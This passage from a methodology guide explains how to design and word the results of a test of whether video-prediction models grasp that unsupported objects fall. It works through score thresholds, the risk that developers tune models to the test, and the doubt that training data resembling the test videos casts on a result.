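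The designer's best protection against tuning is to test models whose weights were already public when the test was announced. Their developers cannot have tuned them to the test, although the training data may contain similar videos by chance. The designer should list later models separately.

### Wording the result

A score below 136 justifies only the statement "With this readout, we found no clear sign that support affects the model's predictions." To claim that the model doesn't predict that unsupported objects will fall, the designer would also need evidence that it can detect the gripper opening and retain that information.

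Two models can reach the same middling total for very different reasons. A model that had learned only about grippers and shelves could pass all 160 of those sets and half of the hook sets, for a total of 200 out of 240, or 83%. The right wording would be: "The model passed every gripper and shelf set but did no better than guessing on hooks." Another model might reach 83% with about 67 passes on each kind of support. Its hook result would be above the 50 passes out of 80 needed to count as better than guessing, so the designer could write: "Support usually affects the model's predictions, including a kind of support that was not in the public examples."

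Suppose a model passes 228 sets (95%), does equally well on hooks and on the clips in which everything rises, and scores the same when the format changes. If its developer reports that the training data contained no look-alike videos, the designer could write: "In rendered scenes with three kinds of support, the model predicted that a box would fall when nothing held it up. None of the narrower rules we tried explains this. We could not check the developer's account of its training data."

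If the developer reports training on many hours of similar videos, or declines to answer, the same 95% score shows only that the model passes this test. We cannot tell whether it has learned that unsupported objects fall or has learned what happens in this kind of video.
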